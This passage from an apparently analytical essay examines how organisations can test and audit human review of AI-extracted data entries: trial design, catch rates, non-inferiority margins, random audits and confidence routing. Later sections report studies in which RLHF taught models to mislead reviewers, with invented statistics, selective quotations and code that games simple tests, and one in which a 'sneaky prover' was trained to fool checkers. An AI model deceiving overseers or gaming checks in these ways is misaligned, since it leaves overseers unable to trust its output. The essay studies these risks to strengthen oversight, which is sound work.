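The trial should recruit the people who will do the work. Irons and colleagues recruited members of the public online, and they acknowledge that professional data curators might be less willing to accept an AI's explanation. But professionals can be poor checkers too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

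The trial should randomly assign these reviewers to the explanation, the quoted passages or the full source, and show all of them the AI's entry. It should count each person in the group they were assigned to, whatever they read. Irons and colleagues excluded any article that someone in the full-text group had judged without opening it, and they replaced people who had two or more articles excluded. These rules make sense for measuring how much the full text helps people who open it, but they would make an organisation's existing check look better than it is.

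Reviewers need a "cannot tell" button as well as "accept" and "reject", because access to an AI can make people less willing to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%.

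The AI's advice was nearly always wrong. When no money was at stake, people with access to it answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without. Access also made people less cautious, and paying ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten cents for a wrong one only partly reversed this. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people with money at stake declined to answer 7% of questions with the AI and 39% without it.

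Explanations might therefore do harm by removing doubt. A trial that only lets reviewers accept or reject an entry can't detect this, because a reviewer who is guessing can press "accept" just like one who is sure. The CSIRO trial offered only a tick and a cross. It also asked people how sure they were, but average confidence was almost the same in all three groups, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. A third option, "cannot tell", should count as a catch if the entry is wrong and as an unnecessary lookup if it is right. The size of the effect in an extraction trial is hard to predict, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their AI would get wrong, and nobody has repeated the test with an AI that is usually right.

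Finally, the review tool should record the time reviewers take, since Gartlehner and colleagues found it difficult to track consistently. That should include time spent on entries that reviewers misjudge and on lookups that follow a rejection. Irons and colleagues timed only correct judgements, which took an average of 45.8 seconds with the full article, 33.0 with passages and 25.4 with explanations. Comparing total hours is also better than averaging each task's percentage saving. *Counting the Bandages* gives a hypothetical example in which tasks take 21% longer with AI on average, when each is weighted equally, but total hours fall by 10% because AI saves time on the long tasks.

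### Getting the two rates from published averages

Irons and colleagues report how often people judged correctly and how often they accepted the AI's answer. The differences in acceptance were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the differences in overall accuracy were not (p = 0.08). We can calculate the two rates that matter from overall accuracy and acceptance.

Let C be the correct-acceptance rate and E the error-catching rate. With 70% of answers right and 30% wrong:

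accuracy = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × E

acceptance = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × (1 − E)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes C and leaves 0.3 × (2E − 1). For people with explanations, accuracy minus acceptance is 80.8% − 86.5%, or −5.7 points. Dividing −0.057 by 0.3 gives 2E − 1 = −0.19, so E is about 40%.

| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
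| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The calculated rates agree with the statistics that Irons and colleagues published for wrong answers alone. They report that people with explanations did worse than those with the full article by 1.18 standard deviations, and worse than those with passages by 1.78. Combined with the calculated rates and the overall test, these figures imply that individual catching rates had a standard deviation of about 31 points in the full-text group, 20 with passages and 25 with explanations. Chance alone would produce 21, 19 and 23 points when each person sees four or five wrong answers. We would expect somewhat larger spreads because people also differ in ability.

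People with explanations missed about 60% of the wrong answers, while people with the full article missed 26%. Most of this difference did not show up in overall accuracy, because people with explanations also rejected fewer right answers, and there were more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

More readers of the same explanation wouldn't necessarily help. If three people each have an independent 40% chance of catching an error, a majority of them will catch it only 35% of the time.

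### What the rates mean when errors are rare

Few organisations would use a tool that is wrong 30% of the time. Suppose instead that 3% of entries are wrong and that the rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 entries, 30 are wrong and 970 are right.

| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right entries rejected | 89 | 154 | 19 |

Compared with the full article, explanations let through 10 more errors and avoid 70 unnecessary rejections. If we ignore reading time, explanations are the better choice unless one missed error costs more than about seven wrongly rejected answers. For an error rate *q*, the break-even ratio is:

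(1 − *q*) / *q* × (gain in correct acceptance) / (loss in error catching)

The gain is 7.2 points and the loss is 33.2 points. When 30% of entries are wrong, the break-even ratio is 0.5, so explanations are the worse choice even if a missed error does no more harm than an unnecessary rejection. The break-even ratio is 2.5 when 8% are wrong and 7 when 3% are. In our example, a missed error wastes ten hours and an unnecessary rejection wastes three minutes, a ratio of 200. At that ratio, explanations are the better choice only if fewer than about one entry in 900 is wrong.

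Counting reading time strengthens the case for explanations only slightly. Explanations save about 20 seconds per entry, or 5.7 hours per 1,000, and the 70 avoided lookups save another 3.5 hours. The total is 9.2 hours for 10 extra missed errors, or about 55 minutes per error. *Counting the Bandages* calls this figure the break-even defect cost. If avoiding a missed error is worth more than 55 minutes of reviewer time, reviewers should keep the full text. A trial should report this figure so that readers can decide based on how much a missed error matters to them.

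Passages look better than the full article here. People with passages let through two fewer errors and save slightly more reading time than the 65 extra lookups take. But they tended to be less accurate on the more complex answers, though that difference could be due to chance.

### False trust

Palod and colleagues use false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, to compare displays. With the same symbols, it is:

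*q* × (1 − E) / [*q* × (1 − E) + (1 − *q*) × C]

The error rate *q* appears in both parts of the fraction, so false trust changes when the AI changes, even if the reviewers don't.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 19% | 38% |
| 30% | 11% | 9% | 21% |
| 3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

Each column describes people with fixed rates of catching errors and accepting right answers. Someone who accepts everything from an AI that is wrong 3% of the time has a false trust of 3%, which looks far better than the 11% for people who read the full article when 30% of answers were wrong. False trust is therefore comparable only between groups that judged the same mix of right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues found false trust of 41% to 47% when half of the answers were wrong, and those figures can't be applied to a tool that is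 wrong 3% of the time.

### Why the rates may not stay the same

The calculation for a 3% error rate uses catching rates from a trial in which 30% of answers were wrong, but people behave differently when what they are looking for is rare. In experiments described in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

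Errors are also rare when the extraction tool is good, so reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them than people did in the CSIRO trial, and reject fewer right answers. Suppose readers of the full text catch 50% of errors and wrongly reject 3% of right answers, while readers of explanations catch 30% and wrongly reject 1%. The break-even ratio at a 3% error rate then falls from 7 to about 3. Other plausible rates would raise it, so 7 is only a rough guide.

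Reviewers' beliefs about the tool may matter as well as what they see. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures. When the researcher told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The test used one model, which was given explicit costs, so people may react less sharply.

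An overseer can reduce the problem by not telling reviewers how many entries are wrong and by giving no feedback during the trial. Epping and colleagues found that feedback alone can shift the rates of misses and false alarms. In a field experiment, 290 people labelled cell images on a crowdsourcing platform and learned the correct answer for about a third of them. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among those feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the remaining images and raised more false alarms, even though 20% of the remaining images still showed cancerous cells. Reviewers who get feedback on entries seeded with many errors would also become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work.

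Even without feedback, reviewers will notice that a third of the entries are wrong. An organisation with the resources should also give some reviewers in each group a table with the real proportion of errors, to see how much the two rates change.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose reviewers with the source catch 32 of 40 wrong entries and reviewers with explanations catch 26 of 40. The gap of 15 percentage points isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), so one could truthfully report that the trial found no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect of using explanations runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 34. A trial this small would usually miss even a serious loss, so testing fewer people makes a finding of "no significant difference" more likely even when explanations are worse.

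A non-inferiority trial reverses the burden of proof. The organisation first fixes a margin, which is the largest loss in error catching that it would accept. The explanation passes only if the trial rules out a loss of that size:

loss = error-catching rate with the source − error-catching rate with the explanation

pass if: loss + 1.96 × standard error < margin

With this rule, if reading the explanation is really worse than checking the sources by the full margin, it has a 2.5% chance of passing. An inconclusive result counts as a failure, so running a small trial no longer makes the substitution more likely to pass.

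The number of wrong answers that each group must judge is:

*n* = (1.960 + 1.282)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (margin − true loss)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected error-catching rates with the source and with the explanation. The 1.960 limits the risk of passing a bad explanation to 2.5%, and the 1.282 gives an explanation as good as the source a 90% chance of passing. If both rates are 80% and the margin is 5 points, *n* is 10.51 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 1,345.

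| Margin | Wrong answers judged per group | All entries judged, if 30% are wrong | All entries judged, if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,736 | about 12,500 | about 125,000 |
| 5 points | 1,345 | about 4,500 | about 45,000 |
| 8 points | 526 | about 1,750 | about 17,500 |
| 10 points | 337 | about 1,120 | about 11,200 |

The last column shows why trials need seeded errors even though these affect reviewers' behaviour. The table also assumes that the explanation is exactly as good as the source. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong answers with the source and 78% with the explanation, a trial with a 5-point margin needs about 3,900 wrong answers per group, because it has to distinguish a loss of 2 points from a loss of 5.

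### Setting the margin

The margin should depend on how much harm missed errors do. Suppose that dropping the source saves 25 hours per 1,000 entries and that each missed error wastes ten hours. The time saved then offsets 2.5 extra missed errors. If 30 of the 1,000 entries are wrong, missing 2.5 more lowers the share of errors caught by 8.3 percentage points, and the trial needs about 480 wrong answers per group to rule out a drop that large. If 80 are wrong, the drop is only 3.1 points, and the trial needs about 3,440. These margins are upper limits, because drops that large would cancel out all the time saved.

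The rule needs two more conditions. First, reviewers with the source must catch a reasonable share of errors, such as 70%, so that the explanation can't pass by matching a check that doesn't work. Second, the rule must limit unnecessary rejections, since reviewers who reject everything catch every error. The organisation should write down the margin and both limits before anyone sees the results.

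### How existing trials compare

Each group in the CSIRO trial judged about 243 wrong answers (54 people × 15 answers × 30%), and each group in the experiment by Palod and colleagues judged about 100. Even if two groups had tied at 80%, the confidence interval around the difference would have been about 7 points either way in the CSIRO trial and 11 in the Palod experiment, so neither could have ruled out a 5-point loss.

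The researchers did not set out to rule out a difference. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports the usual sample-size calculation for studies of this kind, which gave about 53 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Irons and colleagues planned for the same goal.

The CAP-IT trial, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of the antibiotic amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, is a medical example of the alternative. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) quotes its rule, which set a margin of 8 percentage points and required the upper end of a 90% confidence interval to fall below it. Under this rule, a treatment that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing, so the test is looser than one using the 95% interval above. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the trial passed easily.

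But the CSIRO trial was large enough to show that its explanations were not a safe substitute for the full article. The calculated loss from using them was 33 points, with an interval of roughly 22 to 44, which is more than any sensible margin would allow. An overseer should therefore start with a pilot of about 100 wrong answers per group, which will reveal a loss of this size in a day or two, and run a full trial only if the pilot shows nothing alarming.

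The trial came surprisingly close to showing that passages can safely replace the full article. Calculations from the published statistics suggest that people with passages caught about 7 points more errors than people with the full article, with an interval from 17 points better to 3 points worse. That would satisfy a 5-point margin, but nobody had fixed a margin in advance. The trial also used only 15 different wrong answers, most of which a relevant passage would plainly contradict. The result is a good reason to include passages in the next trial, preferably with errors of omission.

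### Trials with few reviewers

The figure of 1,345 holds only if all judgements are independent. If each reviewer judges several wrong entries, the required number must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of wrong entries per reviewer and *r* measures how alike one reviewer's judgements are, from 0 to 1.

Suppose *r* is 0.1 and each reviewer judges 15 wrong entries. The factor is then 2.4, so each group needs about 3,230 judgements from 215 reviewers. Giving each reviewer more entries reduces the number of reviewers needed, but never below 135 per group (1,345 × 0.1), which is more than most organisations employ.

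A smaller team can have every reviewer work with both displays, on different documents. A careful reviewer then raises the catching rate with both displays instead of favouring one. If reviewers' differences cancel out fully, 12 people who each judge 112 wrong entries per display would provide the 1,345 judgements. With 30% of entries wrong, each person would judge about 375 entries per display and spend up to 19 hours on lookups in the part with the source.

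In this design, reviewers who open the sources learn where the AI goes wrong and may apply that knowledge when they return to explanations, so half should start with explanations and half with sources. Some reviewers may also be more easily misled by explanations than others, so a result from only 12 people applies mainly to that team. The trial also needs a variety of wrong entries, because a thousand judgements of the same 15 errors would measure how hard those 15 are to spot.

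### Finding the step at which checking fails

If explanations fail the trial, an overseer will want to know whether a better display could make them work. The overseer can't tell from the two rates alone, because a reviewer may miss an error by not looking, looking in the wrong place or misunderstanding what is there. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, show how to separate these failures. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied automatic checks didn't detect.

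In one task, a program meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this defect, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. The researchers traced each of the 71 usable tasks with a hidden defect through the stages a successful check has to pass.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the supplied one | 65 |
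| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 out of 71. The most common failure was doing extra checks but no relevant one. Telling these people to check more would have achieved little, since nearly all of them already did extra checks. Their confidence didn't reveal the problem either, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place.

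For the entry of 212, the stages are opening the report, reaching the withdrawals table, seeing the 11 later withdrawals, realising that they change the total, and entering 201. The review tool can record the first two. For the others, it can prompt reviewers to highlight the text they relied on and to type a corrected value whenever they reject an entry.

Each kind of failure has a different remedy. If reviewers don't open the report, putting the table on the review screen may help. If they open it but read the wrong section, they need a list of places to look for that column. If they highlight the 11 withdrawals and still accept 212, they need a clearer definition of "completed" or more training. The trial should record this last stage separately, because people don't always act on what they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with planted errors, but they revised their ratings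 after only 21% of the wrong outputs, slightly more than the 17% after correct ones.

Before the trial, the overseer should also mark which wrong entries in the explanation group a careful reader could catch from the explanation alone. If reviewers mainly miss these entries, a clearer layout might be enough. If they mainly miss the others, the explanation doesn't contain the evidence, so reviewers of that column need the source.

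The order of the tasks can distort these results. Dissanayake and colleagues showed people how they had done after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do an extra check, but they recognised more of the defects. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. People also fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the contrast may exaggerate the effect. The possible effect is still a good reason to shuffle the entries separately for each reviewer, so that one display doesn't get more of its hidden errors just after an obvious one.

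## Keeping the result valid in use

A passed trial shows how one group of reviewers did with one version of an AI on one set of documents. Any of these can change afterwards. The supplier may replace the model, for example, or reviewers may read less closely once they have approved a few thousand entries. A trial with physicians suggests that many reviewers would not notice if the AI got worse.

### Whether reviewers notice a failing AI

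Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians (over a third of them final-year medical students) to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it worse in steps. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

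The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them classified each recording on their own before seeing the AI's answer, and these unaided classifications did not get significantly worse. Once the AI's accuracy dropped to 60%, physicians did worse with its help than without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

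In the last block, every AI answer was wrong and there were only two options, so the physicians' accuracy is also the rate at which they caught the AI's errors. It was 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who committed to their own classification first. The researchers had expected the opposite. The published spreads imply a margin of error of about 14 points on that gap, so committing first may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Writing down their own view first may still help reviewers with judgement calls, but it now looks weaker as protection against wrong AI answers.

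The physicians' confidence in their own classifications fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led them to doubt themselves instead of the system. But the AI in this trial failed much faster than most real systems would. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture, so we can't tell whether the physicians were reacting to the AI's failure or to the mismatch.

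The published procedure gave the physicians no feedback on their answers. Feedback might have helped them, but it doesn't always work. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted by how well they would respond to a drug. These physicians saw how each treatment turned out but still struggled to learn that the sorting was wrong.

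Reviewers who read only explanations get even less information, because they can't tell from their own work which approvals were mistakes. Someone else has to check the approvals against the sources and count the mistakes.

### Auditing approvals at random

In a random audit, a checker picks approved entries at random and looks up each one in the source, using the same blind search as in the source audit. If 1% of approved entries were wrong, the chance of picking 299 in a row that are right would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. So if 299 audited entries contain no errors, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its approved entries are wrong.

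To rule out an error rate *p* with no errors found, the number of audits needed is:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

This is about 3/*p*. If the audit finds one error, it must be more than 50% larger to reach the same conclusion.

| Error rate to rule out | Audits needed if none is wrong | Audits needed if one is wrong | Hours for an audit with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 3 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 7.5 |
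| 1% | 299 | 473 | 15 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 30 |

If each entry takes three minutes, a 15-hour audit would use up most of the 25 hours that substitution saves on one table of 1,000 entries, but only a small part of the 250 hours it saves on ten such tables.

The arithmetic assumes that the checker never misses an error. If the checker finds only 90% of the wrong entries, 299 clean audits rule out an error rate of about 1.1% instead of 1%. The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, so the sample should cover as many reports as possible.

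The organisation must also fix the number of audits in advance. If it throws away each failed batch and starts again, it will eventually get 299 clean entries whatever the true error rate is. But a good process will often fail a test that allows no errors. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 clean audits is 22%. Planning for 473 audits and allowing one error raises the chance of passing to 32%, and a larger sample that allows more errors would raise it further.

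A low error rate among approved entries doesn't show that reviewers are catching anything. If the AI gets 3% of entries wrong and reviewers reject 70% of those, about 0.9% of the approved entries are wrong. The audit result would be the same if the supplier improved the AI until it got only 0.9% wrong and reviewers approved everything. To tell these cases apart, the organisation can keep putting seeded errors into the daily work and remove them before anyone uses the table. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends this test to any executive who relies on human review. A small number of seeded errors gives only a rough estimate, since reviewers who catch 21 of 30 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 52% to 83%.

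The review tool can also track how often reviewers disagree with the AI, with no extra work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, proposes monitoring this alongside periodic audits of how well clinicians perform without AI. If reviewers used to reject 4% of entries and now reject 1%, either the AI has improved or they have stopped checking. The overseer can't tell which from the rejection rate alone, but can use it to decide when to look at the audits and seeded errors.

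### When an audit finds an error

Finding one error in 299 audits raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The error should stay in the count even if it looks like a one-off, because undiscovered errors may look like one-offs too.

The overseer should then find out how many reports have the same problem. If the entry of 212 is wrong because the AI overlooked withdrawals after week 12, it may have made the same mistake in every long trial. Checking that column in all forty reports takes two hours. If a careful reader couldn't have caught the error from the explanation, reviewers need to check that column against the source from then on. If the organisation changes the AI's instructions to fix the problem, it needs a new count, because the earlier audits covered only work done under the old instructions.

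An organisation would need to find seven errors in 299 audits to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is above 1%, but it shouldn't wait for that many before acting. In a non-inferiority trial, an inconclusive result counts against substituting the new treatment for the old one, and the same rule makes sense here. The overseer should write down in advance how many errors it will take for reviewers to go back to checking the sources.

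The pace of the audits determines how long a new fault can go unnoticed. If the error rate jumps to 5% after an update, a checker who audits ten entries a week has a 95% chance of finding at least one error within six weeks, while one who audits thirty a week has the same chance within two. Auditing faster for a while after any change is therefore worthwhile.

### Why audits should be both random and targeted

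A targeted audit covers the entries that seem most likely to be wrong, such as those in difficult columns or with low confidence scores. Suppose 16 of 1,000 approved entries are wrong, and 12 of those are among the 200 with the lowest scores. Checking 50 of those 200 at random would find three errors on average, while checking 50 of all 1,000 at random would find fewer than one.

But the targeted audit cannot find the four unexpected errors among the other 800 entries. It also overstates the error rate, since 3 errors in 50 suggests that 6% of approved entries are wrong when the true figure is 1.6%. An organisation needs targeted audits to find and fix errors, and random ones to estimate how many are left. It should keep the two sets of results separate and choose the random entries only after reviewers have approved them, so that reviewers can't take extra care over the entries that will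 be audited.

### Letting the AI's confidence decide who checks

Some organisations go further and accept the AI's answer without any human check when its confidence is high. Only the low-confidence answers go to people, whose judgement replaces the AI's. This is known as routing.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on their 1,918 sentences. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence. For the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, human raters decided by majority vote. After the raters had gained more practice, the researchers repeated the test with four different displays.

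| Who judged the low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| The AI (no routing) | 87.7% |
| People without help, first round | 89.3% |
| People shown search results and quotations, later round | 91.3% |
| Practised people without help | 90.3% |
| Practised people shown search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Practised people also shown reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Practised people also shown the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

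Routing helped because people were better than the AI on the sentences they received, but it could not correct errors in the sentences the AI kept. We calculate from the published figures that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences it kept because its confidence was high. Even if people had judged all 280 low-confidence sentences perfectly, accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. An organisation that uses routing should therefore ensure that its random audits include entries that no reviewer sees.

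The 91.3% probably overstates what the evidence contributed. That round was open to people who had taken part before, and practised raters reached 90.3% without help. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain from routing might be smaller on new sentences.

The last four rows matter most to an overseer because the display stayed the same while the people changed. On the low-confidence sentences, individual raters without help improved from 67.3% to 74.1% between the second and last rounds. Quotations, which had helped them earlier, no longer made a measurable difference. Raters who saw verdicts and confidence scores as well as quotations got 70.0% right, significantly worse than those with no help. A display that passes a trial with new reviewers may therefore lower the same people's accuracy some months later.

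### A larger and less encouraging test

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also led a broader one, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). It covered tasks closer to AI safety, such as spotting deception in an AI's answers or danger in a robot's plan. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

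The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet gave three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit.

| Group's accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% (three candidates) |
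| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% (smaller questions) |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% (three candidates), 64.5% (smaller questions) |

The first two rows are this study's nearest equivalent of an error-catching rate, but they count right answers to questions the model got wrong when working alone, not rejections of a wrong answer on the screen. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people with help did better on the questions the models got right.

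The researchers collected each condition in separate online studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random, so some of the gap may reflect who took part. Only 11 people worked on the robot plans without help. But the drop was similar with two different models and two kinds of help, which makes it less likely that differences between the raters explain all of it. The randomised experiments on explanations also found an effect in the same direction.

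One result counts against the idea of showing several plausible values side by side on the review screen. When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on questions about which reply a person would prefer. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so it can't have swayed them. Perhaps the wrong candidates had better reasons.

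Routing also did less well than at DeepMind. Its effect on accuracy depends on two kinds of swap:

accuracy with routing = AI's accuracy + wrong AI answers replaced by right human ones − right AI answers replaced by wrong human ones

People without help were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and wrong where Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A perfect router would send people the first group and leave the second to Sonnet, raising accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Sending every question to people would lower it to 62.5%.

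Shi and colleagues tried routing in 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, routing averaged 0.3 points worse than relying on the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. The confidence scores were part of the problem. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% by chance. By contrast, the DeepMind fact-checker's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, and people clearly beat it on the low-confidence sentences.

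Before an organisation relies on routing, it should check both conditions on its own entries. It can choose a threshold using half of the trial data, then use the other half to check whether people are more accurate than the AI below that threshold.

### Training on reviewers' approval

An organisation may be tempted to train its AI on reviewers' decisions, because it collects thousands of them for free. Developers already train chatbots in a similar way, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually train a second model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If reviewers approve entries without opening the source, training on their decisions rewards the AI for writing convincing explanations, whether or not the entries are right.

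A trial result can become outdated this way even if the model never learns to persuade anyone. Suppose an AI makes 80 errors in 1,000 entries. Half are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other half are hidden, and reviewers catch 10% of those, so they catch 40 of the 80 errors, or 50%. Training on their decisions mostly removes the errors they reject, so suppose that 10 obvious errors and all 40 hidden ones remain. Reviewers now catch 13 of 50, or 26%. The finished table is slightly better, with 37 undetected errors instead of 40, but the trial's 50% catch rate is now almost twice the real one.

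The more serious worry is that training adds hidden errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. The training rewards imitated human approval. Thirty-five people then judged the story answers, with three minutes and the full passage for each, and ten students judged the programs, with up to ten minutes for each.

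| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. The story model learned to invent statistics and pick misleading quotations. It also learned to avoid contradicting itself, which removes one of the clues that readers in other experiments relied on. The programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests the students wrote.

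However, the story experiment had a serious flaw, or at least an unusual design. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model had no access to the stories. The model in training received only the beginning of each story, which was too little to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by sounding correct.

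Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, the full text of the stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of the truth. They did not repeat the other story experiment, the programming experiment or the tests with people. They accept that training on approval can give models a reason to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how much this happens in ordinary training.

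Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real reviewers don't have time to check long documents.

Whichever side is right about ordinary RLHF, a reward model that reads the question, answer and argument but not the story is in the same position as a reviewer who reads only the explanation. The flawed version of the experiment is therefore more relevant to an organisation that relies on explanations instead of sources. The repaired version suggests that such an organisation should train only on decisions people made with the source open, such as audit results. Wen and colleagues found a similar result when they rewarded correct answers directly, as the trained models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Customers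 buying an extraction tool should ask whether the supplier trains on users' approvals.

### Training for answers that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems that had known answers. They repeated two steps:

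1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that it accepts.

The sneaky prover is meant to make the verifier harder to fool, so that the helpful prover has to write solutions that are hard to fake. The aim is for the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and catch the sneaky prover's errors, both at a high rate.

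The effect of the training carried over to people with limited time, who judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at fooling people. An organisation could have this model write the seeded errors for a trial.

The prover was most accurate when trained only for correctness, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. Training it to be checkable as well lowered its accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), avoids this loss by using two models. A solver is trained for correctness, and a translator turns its solution into a form that a weaker model can check. Because the translator writes its explanation after the solver has reached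 a solution, the training also has to keep the explanation faithful to that solution.

A maths problem contains everything needed to check its answer, but an extracted entry has to be checked against its source. Training an AI to write explanations that are easier to check could make the subtraction clearer and the page references more useful, but the reader would still need to check the withdrawals table.

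### When to run a new trial

Some changes invalidate the trial result, while others only make it doubtful. For most changes, it is sensible to start with a pilot with about 100 wrong answers per group, then run a full trial if the change is large or the pilot results look worse than before.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new model writing the summaries | Its errors and explanations may be of a different kind |
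| Training on reviewers' decisions | The remaining errors are the ones reviewers miss |
| A new display, especially one that adds verdicts or confidence | Reviewers may rely on the AI more |
| A new routing threshold | Reviewers see an easier or harder mix of entries |
| New kinds of document, columns or definitions | Explanations may omit evidence that they used to include |
| New reviewers, or much less time per entry | The people in the trial may have been more careful |
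| A large change in the AI's error rate | Reviewers may look less hard when errors are rare |
| A new use for the table | A missed error may cost more than the margin allowed for |

Suppliers don't always announce the first two. To detect them, an overseer can keep a fixed set of reports with known correct values, run the tool on it every week, and compare both the entries and the explanations with earlier runs. Running the set several times at the start helps show how much variation is normal.

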